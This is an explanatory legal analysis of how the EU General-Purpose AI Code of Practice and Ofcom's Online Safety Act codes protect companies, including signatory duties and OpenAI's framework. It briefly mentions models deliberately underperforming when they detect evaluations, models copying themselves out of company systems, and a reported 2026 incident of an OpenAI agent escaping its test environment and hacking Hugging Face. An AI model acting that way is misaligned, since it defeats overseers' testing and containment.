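# Codes of practice as a safe harbour for AI developers under the EU AI Act and the UK Online Safety Act

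## What is a code of practice that a regulator endorses?

A code of practice is a document listing measures a company can take to meet broader legal duties. Legislators use codes when they want to place a duty on a whole industry but cannot, or would rather not, write the technical detail into the statute. In the European Union, developers of the most capable AI models can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code). In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator, Ofcom, issues codes under the Online Safety Act for social media, search engines and some AI services. In both places, a company that follows the code gains some protection against a finding that it broke the law. Lawyers call a rule that gives such protection a safe harbour.

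The EU's AI Act shows why developers and regulators might want such a code. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", broadly the large-scale harms that very capable models could cause. It does not say which tests amount to an assessment, or how far a developer must reduce a risk before releasing a model. A company could spend months on testing and learn afterwards that the regulator had expected different tests. The regulator, in turn, must decide what counts as enough in a field where methods change every few months.

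### Three ways to settle what a duty requires

The regulator could examine each company's plan and approve or reject it, so the company would know whether its plan was acceptable before acting. But the regulator would need the staff and expertise to judge every plan, and companies would have to delay their products while it did so. The AI Act uses a version of this design for some high-risk AI systems, a class of finished products that it regulates separately from models. An outside body assesses those systems before they go on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the Commission that job for certain systems under EU-level supervision.

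Under self-certification, the opposite arrangement, the company decides for itself that it complies, records its reasons, and justifies them if an authority asks. This is quick and cheap, but the company has an interest in finding that it complies, and it learns whether the regulator agrees only when a dispute begins. Under the AI Act, for example, a provider may conclude that its own product falls outside the high-risk class if it documents the assessment before putting the product on the market.

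Under the third design, the regulator endorses one code that all companies may follow. The regulator works through the difficult questions once, and companies can read the answers in advance. The drawback is that one text has to suit companies with very different products, and any omission affects everyone who relies on it. The EU Code and Ofcom's codes both follow this design, and neither is compulsory. A developer that does not adhere to the EU Code must show compliance by what the AI Act calls alternative adequate means. The Online Safety Act similarly allows a service to take alternative measures instead of those in an Ofcom code. An analysis from early 2025, *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, identifies the codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the closest precedent for the EU Code.

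### How much legal weight a code can carry

Endorsement by a regulator can mean very different things in law. The table runs from the weakest effect to the strongest.

| Legal effect | What it means for a company that follows the document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mere guidance | The company learns how the regulator understands the duty, but the statute attaches no consequence to following the advice. | Ofcom's guidance on protecting women and girls |
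| Evidence a court must consider | A court has to weigh the document where it is relevant, and may still decide either way. | Ofcom's codes |
| Recognised way to demonstrate compliance | The company may rely on the document to show that it complies, and the regulator may still conclude that it does not. | The EU Code |
| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator starts from the assumption that the company complies and needs evidence to displace it. | European harmonised standards |
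| Deemed compliance | The law treats the company as having met the duty, and the regulator cannot argue otherwise. | Ofcom's codes |

The last three effects are all safe harbours. The EU Code has the first of these, which is weak. It gives a company less protection than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A company that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes it has met the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the EU Code creates no such presumption, and the European Union's 2026 amendment describes the codes as having "limited legal effect".

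Ofcom's codes appear twice in the table because they affect both the companies that follow them and those that do not. Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a service that takes the recommended measures is treated as having complied with its relevant duties. Under section 50, departing from a code does not in itself create legal liability, but courts must take the code into account where it is relevant to a question before them, and so must Ofcom when it investigates or enforces.

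The scale measures how firmly a document protects a company, not how demanding its measures are, so a code could protect a company completely while requiring very little of it.

### Whom the two Acts regulate

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems, meaning products and applications, while Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models underneath them. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Large language models are the usual example. The Act places its duties on the provider, the company or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market.

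The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited people to help draft the EU Code, sets out these duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

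Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models and test them adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

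The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these providers through its AI Office. Its guidelines on the new duties set out a staggered timetable (European Commission, 2025). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

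Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Its main safety duties, in Part 3, apply to providers of search services and of user-to-user services, where people can encounter content that other users have posted or generated. The Act calls both "Part 3 services". The central duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, and others cover matters such as content reporting and complaints. Training a powerful model does not bring an AI developer under Part 3 unless it also provides a Part 3 service. Ofcom enforces the Act. The illegal content duties have applied since 17 March 2025 and the children's safety duties since 25 July 2025.

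### How the EU Code was made

The AI Office organised the drafting, but independent experts wrote the text. The Office launched the process in July 2024, planned to finish in nine months, and appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, another with identifying and assessing systemic risks, a third with mitigating those risks, and the last with providers' internal governance. The chairs wrote a first draft from the responses to a public consultation, which the European Commission put at almost 430. Participants then commented on successive drafts, in online meetings or in writing, and the chairs revised the text.

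Thirteen experts led the work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the press release that accompanied the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission counted over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations. On a later question-and-answer page, it reported more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

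From the start, the AI Office planned separate workshops for model providers and the chairs in every drafting round, because the Code was mainly addressed to providers. It promised to share the minutes with the other participants, but the companies that would later rely on the Code still had more contact with its drafters than most others did. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged near the end of the process that late changes had removed public transparency provisions and weakened risk assessment and mitigation. They also objected that most providers had, according to reports, seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

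The process also overran its May 2025 deadline (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and the Commission published the Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The delay was a risk for the industry, because the Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers if no code had been finished by 2 August.

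The finished Code has three chapters, which contain twelve commitments by Digital Policy Alert's count. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for those whose models carry systemic risk. A provider can become a signatory by signing the whole Code or only some of its chapters.

Before the published Code could take on its legal role, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the EU's member states, had to assess whether it adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before those duties took effect. The Board reached the same conclusion.

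The Commission could originally also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. Nobody had settled exactly what that phrase meant. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* raised the possibility that approval might turn a voluntary code into rules for every provider, including those that had refused to sign. The EU removed the power in July 2026 because its legislators considered formal approval not strictly necessary for codes that grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission still assesses whether a code covers the duties, now taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

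A second code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, appeared on 10 June 2026 (Reed Smith, *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*). Like the EU Code, it has received a finding of adequacy.

### How Ofcom makes its codes

Ofcom enforces the duties in the Online Safety Act and also writes the codes of practice, which set out measures that satisfy those duties. Section 41 requires it to write separate codes on terrorism and on child sexual exploitation and abuse, one or more codes on the other Part 3 duties, and one on fraudulent advertising for certain categories of service.

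Before finalising a draft code, Ofcom must consult, among others, the Secretary of State (the responsible government minister), representatives of providers, users and children, people who have suffered relevant harm, the Information Commissioner, and experts in human rights, public health and new technology. For codes on illegal content and fraudulent advertising, Ofcom must also consult experts in criminal law enforcement and national security.

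The draft then goes to the Secretary of State, who normally has to lay it before Parliament. Either House can block it by a vote within 40 days. If neither does, Ofcom must issue the code, which comes into force 21 days later. The Secretary of State can send a draft back for changes, but only on listed grounds such as national security, public safety or the country's international obligations. They cannot order Ofcom to include a particular measure. After most such directions, both Houses must vote to approve the revised draft. Ofcom can skip consultation and the parliamentary stage for minor amendments if the Secretary of State agrees.

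The UK's procedure is heavier than the EU's, and the legal effect of the UK codes is a good reason for that. If taking certain measures conclusively satisfies a duty, whoever chooses the measures decides the least a company must do to comply. It makes sense for elected politicians to have a veto over that choice. By the same reasoning, the EU's legislators decided that codes with a weaker legal effect did not need formal approval.

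Under section 51 of the Online Safety Act, each of the main British duties also applies only from the day the first code about it comes into force. A slow regulator could therefore have kept the Act's central provisions from taking effect, so Parliament gave Ofcom 18 months from the passing of the Act to submit the most important first drafts, with a single extension of up to a year. In the EU, by contrast, the duties on model providers would have begun on 2 August 2025 even without a code.

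## What legal protection does signing the EU Code give?

A company that signs and follows the EU Code can use this to show the Commission that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Commission has said it will base its supervision of such a company on the Code, but it has not promised to find the company compliant, and the Act does not require it to.

### What the Act lets a provider rely on

The protection comes from two almost identical provisions. Article 53(4) covers the duties of every provider of general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) covers the additional duties for models with systemic risk. Both allow a provider to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that comply with a European harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that neither adheres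 to "an approved code of practice" nor complies with a standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendment, which lawyers call the Omnibus, left this wording unchanged.

The difference between codes and standards is unlikely to be a drafting mistake, because the legislators wrote "presumption of conformity" in the sentence on standards but not in the one on codes directly before it.

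The protection also depends on following the Code, and a company that signs only declares that it intends to do so. The European Commission said it asked existing providers to sign before August 2025 so that the AI Office would know who planned to follow the Code. A signatory that skips a measure cannot rely on the Code to show that it meets the corresponding duty.

The European Commission called adherence to an adequate code "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" in paragraphs 94 to 100 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). However, it wrote that only compliance with harmonised standards brings a presumption of conformity. The guidelines set out how the Commission will approach enforcement, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

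The Code's objectives contain a similar limit. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they describe the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

### The claim that the Code gives a presumption

Some descriptions of the Code still say that following it creates a presumption of compliance, or something close to it. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a provider that follows the Code can expect regulators to "assume" that it satisfies the matching parts of the Act. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring took nearly the opposite view in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, advising that the Code "does not provide legal certainty" because it is voluntary and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

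A wiki entry is weak authority, but there is a reasonable argument for its reading. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require only companies that follow neither a code nor a standard to put forward alternative means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". A company that follows a code therefore seems to need no such assessment. The Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. In everyday supervision, officials would then mostly check whether a company took the Code's measures, without reassessing whether those measures are enough.

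But this argument gives codes the effect that the Act reserves for standards, which would make the sentence on standards largely redundant. The legislators have since rejected it too, stating in recital 41 of the Omnibus that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and cannot override its articles, but EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, and this one matches the more natural reading of the text.

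A signatory might also argue that the Commission cannot fairly penalise a company for doing what the Commission had endorsed. EU courts protect legitimate expectations only where an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances. The Commission's statements about the Code are too hedged for that argument to look strong.

The presumption reading is therefore wrong as a statement of law, though it could turn out to be roughly right as a forecast of how the AI Office will usually treat signatories. The dispute over legal certainty is smaller than it looks. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories only "more legal certainty and trust" than they would have if they proved compliance by other methods, which can be true even if a signatory remains uncertain.

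### Who would have to prove what

Suppose a signatory tests a new model following the Code, concludes that the risk of the model helping someone build a biological weapon is acceptable, and releases it. The AI Office later receives evidence that the model gives more help than the tests indicated, and doubts that the signatory has met its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

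If the provider had followed a harmonised standard, it would first have to show that it had applied the standard and that the standard covered this duty. The Commission would then have to treat the provider as compliant unless it had evidence to the contrary. The duty would still apply, but this presumption "shifts the evidentiary burden" (*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026), so the provider would win if the evidence were evenly balanced.

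Under the Code, the provider would produce the same test records and argue that they show compliance. The Commission would have to consider this argument because the Act allows the provider to rely on the Code. But it could weigh the records against the new evidence without presuming that the provider had complied, and it could ask for a fuller explanation, which the provider would still have to give.

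A presumption of conformity would probably make less difference once the Commission seeks a fine. In competition law, where the Commission has fined companies for decades, it has to prove the infringement, and the EU courts would probably expect the same under the AI Act. A signatory would then have the benefit of the doubt even without a presumption. A presumption would matter most earlier, when the company is trying to satisfy officials who are asking questions or considering whether to demand changes to a model.

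Even a full presumption of conformity would protect only a company that could show it had taken the Code's measures, and many of those measures call for judgement. For example, signatories commit to "appropriate" safety mitigations and to setting their own criteria for deciding which systemic risks are acceptable. The Commission could often accept that the Code is adequate and still find that a company had applied it badly.

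### What the Commission decided when it found the Code adequate

In its opinion of 1 August 2025, C(2025) 5361, the Commission assessed the Code but did not examine any company, so the opinion cannot show that a particular signatory complies. According to CADE, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, sets clear objectives and gives providers practical tools, including a standard form for documenting a model. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission linked the Code's commitments to specific legal duties, including technical documentation, serious incident reporting and cybersecurity.

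The Commission did notice one weakness in the EU Code, its lack of formal key performance indicators. Article 56(4) calls for codes to include these agreed measures of whether a code is achieving its aims "as appropriate". CADE reports that the Commission accepted the Code's reporting commitments, particularly those on systemic risk, as adequate for current implementation. The Commission and the AI Board must still monitor and evaluate whether the Code meets its objectives, and without indicators they will have to decide for themselves what counts as success. The Commission can reassess the Code's adequacy later.

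The Code's copyright chapter helps a signatory show that it has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which Article 53 requires. It does not settle whether the signatory actually complies with that law, as the chapter itself states. A rightsholder can therefore sue over training data whether or not the developer signed.

Providers that sign all three chapters must still deal separately with the fourth duty in Article 53(1), which is to publish a summary of training content. The Code's transparency and copyright commitments refer to the first three duties, which concern documentation for the AI Office, information for companies that build on the model, and the copyright policy. For the summary, providers use a separate Commission template, whether or not they have signed the Code.

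### Is an adequate code also an approved one?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Under the original Act, the Commission would approve a code by adopting an implementing act, but it endorsed the EU Code through an opinion that found it "adequate". On a strict reading, the EU Code is therefore not approved, and signatories must demonstrate alternative means just as non-signatories do.

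That reading would defeat the purpose of the provisions, because a company that used a code would have to prove as much as one that ignored it. The provisions allow providers to rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and do not make approval a condition. In the guidelines, the Commission treats a finding of adequacy as sufficient. Recital 41 of the Omnibus supports this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate".

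The Omnibus has made the strict reading even less plausible. It abolished approval by implementing act, so no code could ever qualify if "approved" still had its narrow meaning. The legislators nevertheless left the word in both articles. The recital that should clarify this cites Article 54(2), which covers the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU, evidently by mistake for Article 55(2). Despite these drafting flaws, a court would very probably read "approved" as "assessed as adequate".

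The Omnibus also made the Commission responsible for deciding whether a code is adequate. Previously the AI Office and the Board assessed codes together. The AI Office was already part of the Commission, so in practice the change is that the Board now only advises. The Commission could therefore find a code adequate even if the member states' representatives on the Board objected, although it would presumably need good reasons.

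### What "general validity" would have added

Until July 2026, the Commission could have gone beyond its opinion by approving a code under Article 56(6) to "give it a general validity within the Union" (the earlier text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*). This might have made the code binding on every provider, or it might only have made it a recognised way to show compliance throughout the EU, leaving companies free to choose another.

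The case for a binding effect starts from the Commission's role as the sole supervisor of model providers across the Union. Because of that role, its finding that a code is adequate already has effect in every member state. If general validity only extended a code's recognition across borders, approval would achieve almost nothing. Recital 117 of the Act also presents approval and the imposition of common rules as alternatives, which suggests that the legislators saw them as serving a similar function.

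There are two good reasons to doubt this. The GDPR uses the same phrase for codes of conduct, and companies still decide for themselves whether to join those. Article 56(9) of the Act also gives the Commission a separate power to bind everyone, by adopting common rules if a code is missing or inadequate. The Commission wrote in paragraph 99 of the guidelines that such rules "would be applicable to all providers", but did not write this about an approved code. The voluntary reading seems better, mainly because legislators would probably have used clearer words to make a voluntary document binding on companies that had rejected it.

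Whether approval could make a code compulsory lost most of its practical importance when Article 1(21) of the Omnibus replaced Article 56(6) and removed the power to approve codes. In recital 41, the legislators explained that approval was unnecessary because codes have little legal effect. That fits slightly better with the reading that approved codes would have stayed voluntary, since it would be an odd reason to give if approval could have made them compulsory.

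The Omnibus did not change Article 56(9), so the Commission may still be able to impose common rules. The article allows this if no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deems the code inadequate. The EU Code met the deadline, but it is less clear whether the Commission could impose rules if it later decided the Code was inadequate. The article applies the date only to finishing a code, so a later finding of inadequacy could arguably be enough. Recital 117 seems to apply the time limit to both conditions, which would mean the power lapsed once an adequate code was in place. If the Commission did withdraw its finding of adequacy, signatories would probably lose the right to rely on the Code, since recital 41 ties that right to adequacy.

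### Signing a single chapter

The AI developer xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties by alternative adequate means. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), already stated both facts in a copy from 4 August 2025. The Commission applies the same rule to anyone who leaves out a chapter, so a provider gets the benefit of signing only for the chapters it signed.

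For the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, xAI is in the same position as a company that signed the whole Code. It can rely on its adherence to the chapter it signed, on assessing and limiting those risks, to demonstrate compliance. If the AI Office is not persuaded, xAI can make the same arguments as any other signatory.

xAI has not signed the Code's transparency chapter, so it has to show for itself that it meets the documentation duties in Article 53. These require it to keep technical documentation up to date and give companies that build on its models the information they need. A signatory of the chapter can fill in the Code's form and refer to the commitment behind it. xAI has to choose its own format and explain why the contents satisfy the Act, perhaps by comparing them item by item with the form.

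xAI would have more to explain on copyright. The Act requires a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights, including through state-of-the-art technology. These reservations are notices by which rightsholders refuse to let others mine their works for data. xAI would need to describe how it finds and responds to them, and persuade the Commission that its approach is adequate. It could copy measures from the copyright chapter without signing it, and the Commission might well find them convincing, but it would assess them as xAI's alternative means of compliance.

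For the public summary of training content, xAI has no special disadvantage, because the Code would not have covered that duty anyway.

Some providers may want to sign the Safety and Security chapter even if their models carry no systemic risk, which paragraph 97 of the guidelines allows. The European Commission expects them to specify which models they will apply the chapter to. The chapter gives these providers no legal protection at first, because Article 55 does not apply to them. They would, however, have their procedures ready if one of their models later became powerful enough for Article 55's duties to apply.

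### How long the protection lasts

A signature has no fixed term, but the Code can change. The AI Office has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Office may update the Code in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the Act, and may issue guidance on particular concepts in the meantime. It will share any proposed new text with the signatories and invite them to sign again.

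A company could decline to adopt an updated version of the Code, but the Commission might no longer consider the old version adequate, so it would be unwise to count on it for much protection. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, after which it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Of the 26 companies on the list of signatories in August 2025, not counting xAI, eight are missing from a later version, and three others have joined. The Commission does not explain on its page whether the eight withdrew. None of the eight is a leading model developer.

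Harmonised standards are eventually supposed to replace the Code. The Commission's guidelines describe codes as a "temporary tool" until such standards exist. To obtain a standard, the Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that lists the legal provisions the standard should support and sets target dates. A joint technical committee, JTC 21, then drafts the standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* notes that the finished standard has no special legal effect until the EU cites it in the Official Journal. The same applies to international standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) states that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

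*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the current standardisation request as M/613, addressed to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that work on the standards for high-risk AI systems has run past its original 2025 target. The delay was one reason for the Omnibus, which postponed the main duties to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others.

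The delayed standards for high-risk systems would not replace the EU Code, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers. Model providers need standards that cover their duties under Articles 53 and 55. If those took as long as the high-risk standards, companies would rely on the Code for years.

The move from the Code to harmonised standards could also be awkward. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". On a literal reading, a single standard on cybersecurity could end reliance on the whole Code, including the parts on copyright. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that. Recital 117 links the presumption of conformity to standards that the AI Office has assessed as suitable for the relevant duties, and under Article 56(8) the Office is to encourage the adaptation of codes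 as standards emerge. Both provisions make more sense if standards replace the Code gradually, one duty at a time.

If the standards bodies deliver late or produce something unsatisfactory, the Commission can use Article 41 to write common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself by implementing act. Companies that follow them also receive a presumption of conformity for the duties they cover. A model provider could therefore get firmer protection from following these specifications than from signing the Code.

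## What must an EU signatory do, and does anyone approve it before release?

Nobody outside the company has to approve a signatory's model before release. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the signatory to explain how it manages systemic risks, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report its reasoning to the AI Office. The AI Office can investigate afterwards.

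The chapter has ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. The experts who led the drafting expected few companies to need it. In a statement that appears with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Those providers face these deadlines:

| Document | When the company must finish it | When the AI Office must have it |
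|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | No separate deadline | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the company learns that it will |
| Safety and Security Framework | Four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before release | Five business days after the company signs it off |
| Model Report | Before release | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
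| Updated Model Report | Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, otherwise within a reasonable time | Five business days after sign-off, and normally every six months for the company's most capable models |
| First report on a serious incident | No separate deadline | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved |
| Final report on a serious incident | No separate deadline | 60 days after the company resolves the incident |

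OpenAI, a signatory, released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. Readers can compare this summary with the Code. OpenAI explained that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that policy to specific laws, including a Californian statute. A later article, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), describes practices such as testing by outside experts, but does not match them to the Code's individual measures.

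### Notification and the framework

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must first notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training, long before release. If the provider argues that its model is an exception, the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. That decision determines which duties the provider has, but it is not an approval to release the model.

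The signatory then writes or updates its Safety and Security Framework. The framework describes how the company will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable, and what safeguards it would need as a model becomes more dangerous. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

The Code requires the company to have "confirmed" the framework at least two weeks before release. It defines a confirmed document as one that has received the required approvals "under the applicable governance procedures", which in context means the company's own procedures, not approval by an outside body. A company that confirms its framework at the last permitted moment could send it to the AI Office about a week before release, leaving officials little time to study it.

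After release, the company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate. OpenAI has committed to the yearly assessment. It presents important updates to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Finding and testing the risks

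Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and decide which its model poses. For each risk, it describes how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a description such as "moderate".

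Signatories must test with state-of-the-art methods that bring out a model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe and some models may deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. Signatories must also at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give their evaluators enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The company still chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it does not have to send them to the AI Office until the Model Report is due.

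OpenAI covers the same four risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Code sets no such figures. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for every risk except manipulation, for which it is still developing a method. It argues that monitoring after release often addresses manipulation better than testing before release. That may be sensible, but the Code requires both model evaluations and monitoring for each of the four risks.

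### Deciding what risk is acceptable

The Code leaves each signatory to decide how much risk is acceptable. The signatory must divide each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to make that decision. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.

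OpenAI has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second if it meaningfully helps people with only a basic technical background create known threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

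OpenAI runs tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The Code's safety margin calls for this kind of caution. But outsiders could not tell from the published tiers whether OpenAI would release a particular model.

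The public summary contains no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory". The Code lets companies use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the main four. The unredacted framework that the AI Office receives may contain more detail. If it does not, OpenAI would struggle to show that it follows this measure.

After applying its criteria, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withhold the model. A company that released a model after finding its risks unacceptable would clearly break the commitment, but the company itself decides where the limit lies and whether the model has crossed it.

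### Safeguards

The Code mostly lets the company choose its safety mitigations. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring how people use the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and giving vetted users access first. The mitigations must suit the way the company releases the model and withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

The security rules are more specific. Signatories must at least plan for attacks by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. An appendix lists measures such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and background checks. A company does not need the AI Office's consent to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the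 AI Office accepted that new signatories might need time to put the security measures in place, and said it would treat them as acting in good faith.

One objective in the appendix is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. The listed measure is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. OpenAI states that it runs models in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing connections by default. But in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The escape shows that a company can have the listed type of safeguard and still fail to contain a model, though it does not prove that OpenAI broke the Code.

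### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information about a particular model. The signatory must explain in it why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report also includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and a high-level account of how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months.

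A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore first see the full test results three weeks after the public begins using the model.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. They cannot depend on the company financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions, or if the company searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. After a failed search, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

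Outside evaluators cannot veto a release. The company only has to include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision. After release, it must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

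OpenAI describes some of these duties more loosely than the Code does. It says it "may" obtain input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires their involvement. It also says it will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code requires an updated report every six months, with an exception only if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies, and access to tools and other resources have not changed. OpenAI may do more in practice than it promises in the summary, but a reader could not confirm from the summary alone that it meets the Code's commitments.

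### Reporting serious incidents

A signatory's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The signatory has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The period starts when it learns that its model was involved. It must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm.

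The first report covers basic facts such as what happened, who suffered harm and how the company has responded. An analysis of the root cause can follow. Until the company resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so that companies have less reason to stay silent.

These deadlines are precise, but companies can still disagree about what counts as a serious incident. The Code includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition does not expressly mention them, and under the Code the Act's definitions take priority. A company might therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the harms listed in the Act. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI has already reported an incident that the Act may not have required it to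 report.

### Does any step amount to prior approval?

The text gives the AI Office no power to approve or block a release in advance. It requires signatories to give officials access to documents, but it sets no deadline for officials to reply and does not make release depend on a reply. The only permission a signatory might need is to deliver the Model Report late, and the model can already be on sale while the report is outstanding.

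A company can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, by comparing a new model with an older "safe reference" model. One way for the older model to qualify is through the full assessment, provided the company then found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has "received" its Model Report. The AI Office does not need to have agreed with the report, but the model no longer qualifies if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

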